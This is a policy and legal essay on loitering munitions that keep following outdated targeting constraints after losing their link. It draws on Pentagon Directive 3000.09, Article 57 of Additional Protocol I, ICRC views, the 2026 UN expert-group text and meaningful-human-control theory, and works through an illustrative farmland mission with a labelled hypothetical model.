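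Intentions can also change or conflict. Suppose the brigade commander cancels the operation at 10:00 and the operator does not hear of it until 10:20. For those 20 minutes their intentions differ, and the clause refers to both. An outdated order can satisfy the clause for as long as the munition flies if only the intentions at launch count. If current intentions count, a munition without a link cannot check whether it is complying. An expiry time is one solution, because it lets commanders decide before launch how long their intention should stand if nobody can confirm it.

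In a 2021 CNAS paper, Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, proposed principles for using weapons with autonomous functions in combat. He gave the example of LOCAAS, which Pentagon leaders thought riskier over larger areas and longer missions. Commanders therefore have a reason to set time and area limits together, although the directive only lists them side by side.

In the farmland model, the size of the boundary strongly affects how long the time limit can be. At a 5% tolerance, the validity period is 18 minutes for one stretch of farmland but only about four minutes if the boundary takes in four such stretches. If an officer enlarges the boundary to improve the chance of finding a truck but doesn't shorten the time limit, the limit will be far too long.

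### Defenders, critics and the coming update

Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) during work on the revision that the directive's basic approach was still sound. Advocates and experts consulted by Breaking Defense thought the revised directive made the approval process clearer without adding major new limits on development. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which they may do before launch. Contrary to a common belief, it does not require a human in the loop.

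Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons and said it was unclear what "appropriate" means and who decides. The farmland mission supports that criticism. The officers used judgement at 08:50, but the directive does not establish whether that judgement was still appropriate at 11:45. Defenders can answer that commanders must also obey the law of war, which has its own duty to cancel or suspend an attack, but a commander without a link to the weapon cannot cancel its attack.

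The senior review is a safeguard, but it covers types of weapon rather than individual missions. A variant needs a new review if its intended targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved, so moving from open desert to towns might require one, but a new family moving onto the same farmland would not. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The clause on ending an engagement still applies after a waiver, but officials no longer have to check that the design complies with it. The U.S. Congress' legislative text *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons.

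Opinions differ on how the directive should be updated. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary on 12 June with concerns about a rapid revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or curtails human judgement. Shorter testing would be a particular problem for out-of-date constraints. A tester can confirm in one flight that a munition stops at its time limit, but needs many different scenarios to find out what it does when a family or a company of friendly troops arrives, or when a ceasefire begins.

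CSIS worries more about delay. It points out that most uncrewed weapons become useless when they lose their link, and that Russia is learning from autonomous systems in combat while the United States deliberates. It also wants the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Such software would then need its own limits, which could include a maximum age for the records it uses. The wider definition still might not have covered the Minab strike, because people helped choose that target.

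The June memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable. CSIS describes controllability as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. If the update applies that requirement to a munition in flight, it will have to define what controllability means once the link has failed.

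## The international duty to foresee changes between activation and strike

The Pentagon leaves commanders to choose their own time limits, but the law of war restricts that choice. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, is the most relevant rule and sets out the precautions an attacker must take. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, but the ICRC regards these precautions as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

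### Who has to notice that an attack has become unlawful

Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and they must not launch the attack if they expect this harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. "Feasible" means practically possible given the military and other circumstances at the time. The ICRC adds in its position paper that attackers need up-to-date information and should keep collecting it until launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

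Once the attack is under way, the attacker must also cancel or suspend it if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The treaty specifies who must verify the target but not to whom the mistake must become apparent. A pilot or an artillery observer would be an obvious candidate, but a munition that has lost its link has neither.

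In the farmland mission from the first section, the link fails at 09:50 and a family returns to a farm at 10:30. The munition's heat camera might detect the family, but software has no legal duties. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, states that the law imposes obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. A soldier across the river might also see the family and tell the officers. The danger would then be apparent to the people with the duty to cancel, but they could not contact the munition, and the law requires only what is feasible. If nobody sees the family, the duty to cancel never arises.

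On this reading, an army could avoid the duty to cancel by not looking. The duties that apply before launch partly prevent this. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If the officers could have used a munition with a fibre-optic cable, or waited to launch until a scout had seen the trucks, the law may have required it. Any breach would then have occurred at 09:30, when they activated a weapon that they knew they might be unable to stop.

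In the farmland model, civilians arrive at least once during 45% of three-hour searches. If jamming breaks the link near the start of 60% of searches, regardless of whether civilians arrive, then in 27% of searches civilians will arrive when nobody can call off the attack.

### When the attack begins

In its position paper, first published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, the ICRC concludes that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation. It reasons that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that users of an autonomous weapon can do this only before activation because they don't choose which object will trigger the strike. It also points to a treaty on land mines, in which several rules usually applied to attacks take effect when someone lays the mine.

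Others may say the attack begins when an object triggers the weapon. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and a munition circling over an empty field has not yet done anything violent. The table applies both views to the farmland mission.

| | Attack begins at activation | Attack begins when a truck triggers the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attack | 09:30 | 11:45 |
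| Age of the photograph at that moment | 1 h 10 min | 3 h 25 min |
| Who could verify the target at that moment | The officers | Nobody |
| Time left to cancel the attack | 2 h 15 min | Seconds |

The later starting point could lead to a stricter standard, because information would have to be current at 11:45, but nobody could meet that standard after losing the link. The ICRC's view places the duty on people who can still carry it out. Its weakness is that officers might treat a careful check at 09:30 as enough for the whole flight, so the ICRC also requires them to anticipate what could change.

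Under the ICRC's definition, each time the weapon selects and strikes something counts as an attack that began at activation. If the munition finds nothing by 12:30, no attack took place, so the officers cannot know at 09:30 whether they have started one. This makes little practical difference, because they have to assess every possible strike anyway.

A harder case is a munition that needs an operator's approval while the link works but searches on its own if the link fails. The ICRC defines activation as the point at which the weapon no longer needs human intervention. If an enemy jammer cut the link at 09:50, this munition would be activated at 09:50. Because the enemy could cause that switch at any time during the flight, the officers who enabled this mode would have to assess the strikes that could follow from a switch at any of those times.

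### Foreseeing every possible strike

The ICRC requires the officers to ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. They must allow for all "reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes" and work out for themselves which changes those are, though they do not have to predict everything. The table considers four changes that could affect the farmland mission.

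| Change | Foreseeable at 09:30? | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A family returns to feed its animals | Yes, if the photograph showed animals | Put every farm on the no-strike list |
| A friendly company crosses the river | Probably, because the army controls its own movements | Forbid crossing until the search has ended |
| Refugees start using trucks like the enemy's | Yes, if refugees and soldiers share the road | Remove trucks from the target description |
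| A ceasefire takes effect | Only if talks were under way | End the search before a ceasefire could begin |

The ICRC's standard might rule out this mission even if nothing changed. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against a type of troop carrier would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Farmers also own trucks, so the officers would have acted unlawfully at 09:30 unless the munition could reliably tell those trucks from the army's.

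The ICRC's preference for targets with a stable legal status, such as tanks, also rules out people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender might look to a sensor like one preparing to fire. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, and others treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

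The military advantage of destroying a target can change even if the target's legal status does not. Destroying a tank may be worth less once its army has begun to withdraw, while the expected harm to people nearby stays the same or grows. An attack that was proportionate at activation could be disproportionate two hours later, even though the munition is still aimed at the right kind of target.

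The ICRC warns of a significant risk, especially in or near towns, that changes after activation will invalidate the earlier legal determinations and precautions. For example, a judgement that was correct at 09:30 can be wrong by 11:45. The law assesses commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an unforeseeable change would not necessarily put the officers in breach, though it would still leave civilians in danger.

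The ICRC wants designers to let users monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It says a weapon that does not allow this must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a back-up, so that the weapon stops working when it no longer serves its military purpose. In the ICRC's view, fitting a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

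That last condition is difficult to build into a munition. Officers can only set a timer to their estimate of how long the purpose will last. If the enemy assault collapsed at 10:00, a timer set for 12:30 would work as designed but leave the weapon active for two and a half hours too long.

### Weapons that can strike several times

A drone carrying several bombs can keep searching for targets after its first strike. Lawyers then have to decide whether each strike is a separate attack or the whole flight is a single attack.

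Whether a flight counts as one attack or each strike counts separately can change the result of the proportionality test. Suppose commanders expect a drone to destroy four supply trucks, and expect one of the strikes to kill a family of five. If the flight is a single attack, they weigh the five deaths against the value of destroying all four trucks, but if each strike is a separate attack, they weigh them against the value of destroying one. They might be allowed to make that strike under the first approach but not under the second.

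The ICRC treats the strikes separately unless they are suitably connected, such as when several munitions destroy the radars of one air defence system. It cites eleven states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, that emphasise the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC argues that even on that approach, an attack must be a finite event with defined limits. Strikes on four trucks from one convoy might count as one attack, but strikes on four trucks that happen to cross the same farmland over three hours probably would not.

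More strikes also mean more chances of a mistake. If each strike has an independent 5% chance of hitting something unlawful, the chance of at least one such strike rises to 19% over four. The strikes may not be independent, however, because the first explosion changes the area. People may run away or come to help the wounded, and at Grdelica the first bomb moved the train before the second arrived. Commanders can easily foresee such changes. They could allow only one strike per activation or require a new image of the area before each strike.

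### The elements adopted in September 2026

The UN expert group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. It contains a "set of elements of an instrument", which states could later turn into a treaty or a non-binding document. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed.

The adopted definition covers weapons capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating the system, as the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Hours before adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that a system's capability matters, regardless of its intended purpose. A munition that can strike without approval could therefore count as autonomous even if its operators always approve its strikes.

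According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, In den Bosch also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people themselves have chosen, such as a particular formation. Like the Pentagon's definition, this does not limit how long before the strike people may choose the group.

Paragraph 36 covers human judgement and control. The table compares the corresponding part of the December 2025 draft with the draft that states had at the start of the final session. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises the later draft, and the ICRC's working paper describes the change about types of target.

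| Subject | December 2025 draft | Draft before the final session |
|---|---|---|
| Duration and area | Listed among the limits that keep effects foreseeable and controlled | Still listed |
| Number of strikes | Listed among the limits | Still listed |
| Changes to mission parameters | The system cannot "significantly" modify them without human intervention | Only a human can change the target and mission parameters |
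| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon |
| Types of target | Restricted to "military objects" within a defined perimeter | Limits on target types, but no restriction to military objectives by nature |

The terms "significantly" and "and/or" in the December draft mattered most for outdated constraints. "Significantly" would have left room for the software to make smaller changes. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that observers objected to the word in January. With "and/or", a munition with a timer but no working link could have met the deactivation requirement. The ICRC's position paper is stricter because it treats self-destruction as a fallback for weapons that people cannot stop.

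Delegations continued to change the wording during the final week, so the draft in the right-hand column is not the adopted text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one debate that week, shows how much they disagreed. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" might turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC pointed out that some measures already required only that users be able to do something, not that they do it. It also noted that the text set no maximum area or period. A three-hour search and a three-day search could both meet a requirement to limit duration.

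A revision removed the number of engagements from the text, and the ICRC joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking for it to be put back. The ICRC insisted that the measures were a minimum and all necessary. Canada replied that they should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations.

The debate also covered a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". That wording would have affected a munition that had lost its link. Singapore objected that it seemed to demand constant human control, and gave the example of an air defence system with only seconds to stop an incoming threat. The objection is strong for air defence but does not apply to a drone that searches for three hours. Very little can change in a few seconds, so drafters could have exempted short engagements and kept the requirement for long ones.

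Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. The United Kingdom based its argument on Article 57, under which attackers must judge expected effects and then apply those judgements through measures of control. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but it does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. The circumstances of the farmland attack include whatever is true at 11:45, when it is too late to change the weapon's design or the mission plan.

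Before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised earlier. It also said that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of use. On this reading, the farmland munition could comply for its entire flight, because officers had authorised its parameters that morning. Türkiye did not say how recent the authorisation had to be.

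In den Bosch later told the committee preparing the treaty's review conference that the adopted elements require control and human judgement and include measures for exercising them. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria told the same committee that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were deleted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

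### Who may change an outdated constraint

If only a human may change the mission parameters and no human can communicate with the munition, an outdated constraint stays as it is. The munition can keep following the constraint, let it expire at a time the officers set, or stop if a condition such as a lost link occurs. It cannot add a new no-strike circle around the family, even if its camera detects them.

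A munition that could enlarge its boundary to pursue a truck might strike where nobody had checked for civilians. This is a good reason to prevent software from changing its limits, but a complete ban also prevents changes that would make the attack safer.

A less restrictive rule could let the software remove permissions but never add them. Let P₀ be the set of strikes that the officers permit at activation, each defined by its place, time and type of target. Let P(t) be the strikes still permitted at time t. For any later time t₂ and earlier time t₁, the rule is

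P(t₂) ⊆ P(t₁) ⊆ P₀.

⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. An expiry time empties the set at a fixed hour, and a default-to-abort rule empties it when a stated condition is met. The subset rule would also allow smaller removals, such as a 300-metre circle around a farm where the camera has detected people. The software would not be allowed to restore permission if the people then disappeared from view, because they might have gone indoors.

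Türkiye's reading would probably allow this if the officers authorised it before launch, because the software would be acting within human-approved parameters. A stricter reader could object that a new no-strike circle changes those parameters, and that only a human may change them. A future text could settle the question by allowing software to narrow its permissions but not widen them.

Narrowing the mission constraints would not always make an attack safer. If the munition rejects one truck, it might select another with more people nearby, hidden from its camera. An enemy could also place heaters beside trucks to imitate people, which might protect the trucks more cheaply than a jammer. The munition could respond only to changes that its sensors detect.

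| Response after losing the link | Changes it can protect against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the constraint | None that the constraint did not already cover | The strike may rest on old information |
| Let permission expire | Any change, once the time has passed | No protection from changes before then |
| Stop because the link has failed | Any change after the munition stops | The enemy can defeat the attack by jamming |
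| Remove some permissions | Only changes that the sensors detect | The software may be deceived or choose a worse target |

The ICRC's interpretation of Article 57 makes it hard to justify following the original constraints for the full three hours, although the article does not prescribe any particular one of these responses. The officers would need good reason to believe that nothing relevant would change before 12:30, and in the farmland model, civilians arrive during nearly half of such searches. The officers could meet the standard more easily with a much shorter expiry time, or with a rule that stopped the attack at 09:50.

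### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push at the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the level of support halfway through the conference. Russia had told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

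The talks ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

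The expert group will continue drafting until 2028, and the conference left the group to recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group could use that time to add a maximum age for targeting information or a rule on what a weapon must do when its link fails. All 128 parties would have to agree to either proposal, and Russia and Türkiye had opposed new binding rules before the conference began.

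## How much human judgement is left in constraints that have aged

States agreed in September 2026 that autonomous weapons need human judgement and control, but they did not agree on how old that judgement may be. Türkiye, for example, reads the text as allowing a weapon to act within parameters that a person authorised earlier. The argument against relying on such an authorisation for hours has five steps:

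1. Before launch, a person judges certain strikes acceptable, for reasons that depend on the circumstances.
2. The person enters the conclusion into the weapon as a constraint, but not the reasons.
3. The circumstances change during the flight.
4. The weapon cannot tell whether the reasons still hold.
5. The later a strike comes, the less of that person's judgement it reflects.

### What the officers judged and what they wrote down

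Reasons for permitting a strike usually depend on circumstances, and several armies' manuals reflect this. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, under the British manual, staff are to keep reviewing their target lists, because a headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit using it leaves. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require staff to keep reassessing a target after it is on an approved list. Under the Norwegian manual, soldiers who lose sight of a person they intend to attack must identify that person again. Other reasons hardly age. In the farmland mission, a rule against striking the clinic is as sound at 11:45 as it was at 08:50.

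The officers never made one of the judgements that, according to the argument, will fade. Sari divides the verification of a target into four tasks, which are gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal category, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. Before launch, the officers can decide that enemy supply trucks are military objectives, but they can't confirm anything about the truck that arrives at 11:45, because they don't know it exists. An operator who marks a vehicle on a video feed has judged that vehicle, and this judgement can go out of date. The farmland officers judged only the area, the type of target and the purpose of the attack.

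Some constraints also contain part of the reasoning behind them. A rule against striking when people are within 100 metres puts one of the officers' reasons into the software, whereas the boundary is a list of coordinates and doesn't show that they drew it there because their own troops were west of the river. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, suggest going further and programming a limit on civilian harm for each type of target. They consider one civilian per enemy tank generally reasonable in intense fighting, and think later software could raise the limit for a concentration of tanks. Such a number still leaves out most of the reasons behind it. If the fighting dies down at 10:00, destroying a tank may no longer justify any civilian deaths, but the limit in the software stays at one.

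Whether a weapon can detect that the reason for an attack has lapsed depends on what its sensors measure. Sari contrasts the Harpy with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software compares the camera image with learned features of a target type. The Harpy homes in on the radar signal that defines its target category, and breaks off if the signal stops. A truck's outline is only indirect evidence of military use, and it stays the same if soldiers sell the truck to a farmer.

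A constraint does not go out of date just because time passes. If nothing relevant changes, a strike at 11:45 is still the strike the officers wanted, even though nobody could have stopped it after 09:50. The last step of the argument is therefore more accurate as a claim about probability: the later the strike, the less likely it is that every reason for it still holds.

The table adds two invented rates to the farmland model. While the link worked, the officers could have called off the attack if their own troops moved or its purpose lapsed, so the model counts these changes only from 09:50. The rate is 0.05 per hour for the friendly company crossing the river and 0.1 per hour for the purpose lapsing.

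| Time | Farmland is empty | Company is still west of the river | Purpose still stands | All three hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:50, link fails | 86% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| 10:30 | 85% | 97% | 94% | 77% |
| 11:45 | 84% | 91% | 83% | 63% |
| 12:30 | 83% | 88% | 77% | 56% |

By 09:50 the photograph has lost most of its value, so nearly all the later decline comes from the other two reasons. An officer who considered each reason separately at 11:45 might find every figure tolerable and overlook the more than one in three chance that at least one has failed. The last column assumes that the three are independent. If the enemy assault collapses, the purpose lapses and the company probably crosses the river in pursuit, so these two reasons may fail together. That dependence would raise the chance that all three hold above 63%, but not above 83%, the lowest of the three separate figures.

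### Judging before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, argue that people still make the judgements the law requires in an attack with an autonomous weapon, but make them earlier, when they program the weapon and when a commander orders it into battle. The programmed limits then work as "shut-down criteria" that determine when the weapon disengages or requests guidance from an operator.

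They write that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. In their example, a weapon's limits are based on a study of daily life in the target area, and the study is out of date by the time of the attack. They add that commanders who expect jamming should recognise that launch will probably be their last chance to exercise judgement.

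The commander's decision at 09:30 therefore depends on the whole flight that follows. Based on the same photograph, it could be reasonable to activate a munition for 15 minutes but not for three hours. Schmitt and Thurnher give no figure for how long is too long. Some of their optimism also depends on being able to reprogram a weapon remotely, for instance after a report of displaced civilians in the area, but the farmland munition could not have received such a report.

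William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, is more cautious. In *Autonomous Attack*, Boothby (2015) says the evaluative assessments attackers must make, such as those about precautions, are an especially difficult part of applying the law to autonomous attack. According to Sari, Boothby has also written that weapons that make their own attack decisions are unlikely to comply with the targeting rules for the foreseeable future, except in unusual battle spaces without civilians. On that view, precautions taken before an attack stay valid for about as long as the attacker can be confident that civilians will stay away. That could be many hours over open ocean, but it is 18 minutes on the farmland for a commander who accepts a 5% chance that civilians are present.

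Two other lawyers whom Sari cites disagree about how much can be judged in advance. Marco Sassòli accepts that planners may be far from an attack in both time and place, as long as they define the parameters and make sure the weapon has the information it needs to apply them. A munition without a link may well fail that second condition. Daniele Amoroso thinks that deciding beforehand how much civilian harm would be proportionate is adequate only for planned missions with weapons that cannot loiter. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), writing for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, did not settle how long an advance assessment stays valid after activation or whether anyone has to keep it current.

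### Control over each attack

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, coined the term "meaningful human control", according to UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016) called for such control over every individual attack. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported a similar requirement at an international meeting, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*.

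Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense. Article 36's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) summarises what they think control needs:

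- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
- timely human action and the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard.

The farmland mission does badly on two of these. The officers' information about the context was 70 minutes old when they activated the munition, and nobody could intervene after the link failed. The mission could still meet the other two, since the munition may work as its designers predicted and everyone knows which officers launched it.

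Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) takes as its basic model a system that analyses sensor readings over a period and then applies force at a particular time and place. The user knows the period but not the moment of attack, so controlling the attack requires controlling how long the period lasts. Maya Brehm argued in a 2017 briefing for the Geneva Academy that people should bound every attack in time and space so that they can recognise changed circumstances and adjust. A time limit therefore ends the permission to attack and also obliges someone to look again before giving a new one.

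Bode and Watts want a person to assess each target directly and in real time, and call this standard a "firewall" for complying with the law and ethics. They argue that loitering munitions combine sensor-based targeting with growing range and endurance, so people know less about where, when and against whom force will be used. A person may then keep formal authority over strikes they cannot foresee, which makes control "more nominal than meaningful".

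*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that the law's rules on precautions do not require human judgement in targeting at all. Sari takes a position between that and Article 36's. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target continues until someone or something has classified the object about to be hit, whereas the Red Cross holds that users must complete their legal assessments at activation. Sari would let a machine classify the object if it can do so well enough and if the military disadvantage of involving a human would outweigh the protection this gives civilians. Sadjad Soltanzadeh (2026), whom Sari cites, disagrees and holds that precautions depend on continuous human judgement.

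Sari lists three ways to handle the assessment that remains after activation: return it to a person, automate it, or program the weapon to disengage as soon as it detects a risk to civilians. Only the last two are possible without a communications link. Sari thinks machines cannot yet weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which leaves disengagement for most loitering munitions. Sari warns that relying on it will severely limit their usefulness.

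### Whether the weapon responds to the officers' reasons

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a more exact test. They build on guidance control, an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, a person controls an action if it comes from a process in that person that would have responded to good reasons to act differently. For autonomous systems, they propose two necessary conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must be able to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

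The farmland mission meets the tracing condition fairly easily, because the officers wrote the constraints and activated the munition. It meets the tracking condition less easily. The officers drew the boundary along the river to keep their own troops out of danger. When the company crosses the river at 11:00, that reason still holds, but it now counts against striking anywhere near the company, and the munition behaves as it did before.

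The ceasefire is a different kind of failure because the officers no longer want the attack. When the company crosses the river, their reason stays the same and a fact changes. After the ceasefire begins, the munition still tracks the reasons they had at 08:50. If that were enough for meaningful control, every weapon that followed its original instructions would meet the condition, however old those instructions were, and the condition would not rule out much.

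Tracking also implies that control can end before anything goes wrong. The condition concerns what the system is able to respond to, so when the link breaks at 09:50, the munition fails it for every reason that its own sensors cannot detect, even though the company is still west of the river. A munition with a heat camera and a rule to stop when people appear keeps some ability to respond to their presence, but not to the other reasons.

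An expiry time satisfies the condition only weakly, because it depends on the officers' forecast of when their reasons will lapse. Like a heating timer, and unlike a thermostat, it does not respond to current conditions. The munition may therefore stop while the attack is still justified or continue after it no longer is.

### Soldiers who act on old orders

Defenders of old constraints can point out that soldiers also act on old orders. A patrol may leave at dawn, lose its radio and attack at noon. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974, and stopped only when a former commander came in person to relieve him of his orders.

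Many armies reduce this problem through mission command, in which commanders explain the purpose of an operation and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it. A sergeant ordered to destroy trucks in the farmland who sees the family at the farm can wait until the truck has driven on, or let it go. That breaks the order as written but fits what the officers would have wanted. Suchman argues in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that military rules, unlike rules in computer science, always require interpretation. The sergeant's attack at noon therefore rests on a new judgement as well as the officers' old one, while the munition's strike rests only on the old one.

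A sergeant without a radio would not hear of the ceasefire either, and might be too frightened or too obedient to depart from the order. Soldiers also misjudge what they see, and misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. A patrol therefore has an advantage over a weapon mainly when its soldiers can see that circumstances have changed and have time to think.

A gun crew that fires at a map reference at a fixed time may be a closer match for the munition, since the crew cannot see the target and adds no judgement about it. Armies accept this, but headquarters can usually telephone the crew until they fire, and the shell lands soon afterwards, so the judgement behind it need not be hours old.

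### Bad supervision and evasive commanders

Live supervision has also failed badly, most clearly in Kabul in 2021. Roff and Moyes's second premise accounts for this, because a person can approve a strike within seconds of seeing the target and still not understand it. That doesn't make an older judgement good enough, and even a poor check can help. If civilians are present at 16% of planned strikes, and an operator notices them six times in ten and calls off those strikes, about 6% of planned strikes would go ahead with civilians present, instead of 16%. This figure doesn't count cases where operators mistake innocent people for enemies, which also happened in Kabul.

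Live approval is also only part of human control. CNA (2018) argued that control is most effective when people exercise it over the entire targeting process. From 2009, planners in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before an operation. The available data suggested that such measures reduced civilian casualties without any apparent harm to the missions. In a 2025 paper that Sari cites, Bode similarly places agency in the relations between people and machines instead of in either alone. The farmland strike depended on an analyst, several officers and the munition's designers, and their contributions become outdated at different speeds. The analyst's reading of the photograph may be useless by 11:45 while a study of when farmers feed their animals is still accurate.

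A more practical worry is that short validity periods will lead commanders to write broader constraints. If the munition has only 15 minutes to find a truck, an officer may enlarge the search area or loosen the target description to improve the odds of finding it. A rule that shortens the time limit in proportion to any increase in the area would remove the gain from enlarging it. Target descriptions would need a separate limit, such as a maximum share of false matches in tests on local civilian vehicles.

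A short validity period might also lead commanders to shell the road instead of using loitering munitions. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that banning autonomous weapons could endanger civilians in the same way, by leaving armies with less precise alternatives. But the law already requires an attacker to choose the feasible means that will harm civilians least. If the munition would have been safer than artillery even after three hours, that is a reason to compare the two on the day, but it doesn't make a three-hour-old photograph more informative.

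### Fading or ending

Confidence in the officers' reasons declines gradually but does not reach zero, because even when the photograph is no longer useful, their judgement about this kind of place on this kind of day remains.

One test of whether that is enough is whether the officers would have permitted the strike without the photograph. If they would have, its age matters little. If they permitted the strike only because the fields looked empty at 08:20, then by 11:45 the munition is operating under a permission they would not have given on the remaining information.

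Confidence can fall gradually, but a permission has to end at a particular moment because the munition either strikes or does not. With the weights given earlier to a wrongful attack and a missed one, continuing is the better choice only while the attack is at least 91% likely to be right. The chance that all three of the officers' reasons held was already 86% when the link failed, so on these figures the munition should have stopped at 09:50. A different commander could defend a different threshold, but if the commander sets none, the permission in effect lasts until the fuel runs out.

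Choosing an expiry time is itself a demanding judgement, because the officers have to estimate how long each reason will last and weigh a missed attack against a wrongful one. A strike shortly before the expiry reflects their decision that the information would still be good enough at that moment. If they copy yesterday's 30 minutes into today's file, or leave a manufacturer's default unchanged, nobody has made that decision about this farmland.

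The expiry time can also become outdated before it is reached. Suppose the officers allow 30 minutes because the road is quiet, but shelling drives villagers onto the road ten minutes after the link fails. The remaining 20 minutes are based on a forecast that is now wrong, and the munition cannot shorten them.

A rule that stops the attack when the link fails is less likely to go out of date. The officers chose it because they would rather let a truck escape than allow a strike that nobody can call off, and that reason does not depend on who is in the farmland at 11:45. The rule could still become the wrong choice if the trucks turned out to be carrying something that would decide the battle. The place the officers choose for the munition to come down can also go out of date, like any other fail-safe location.
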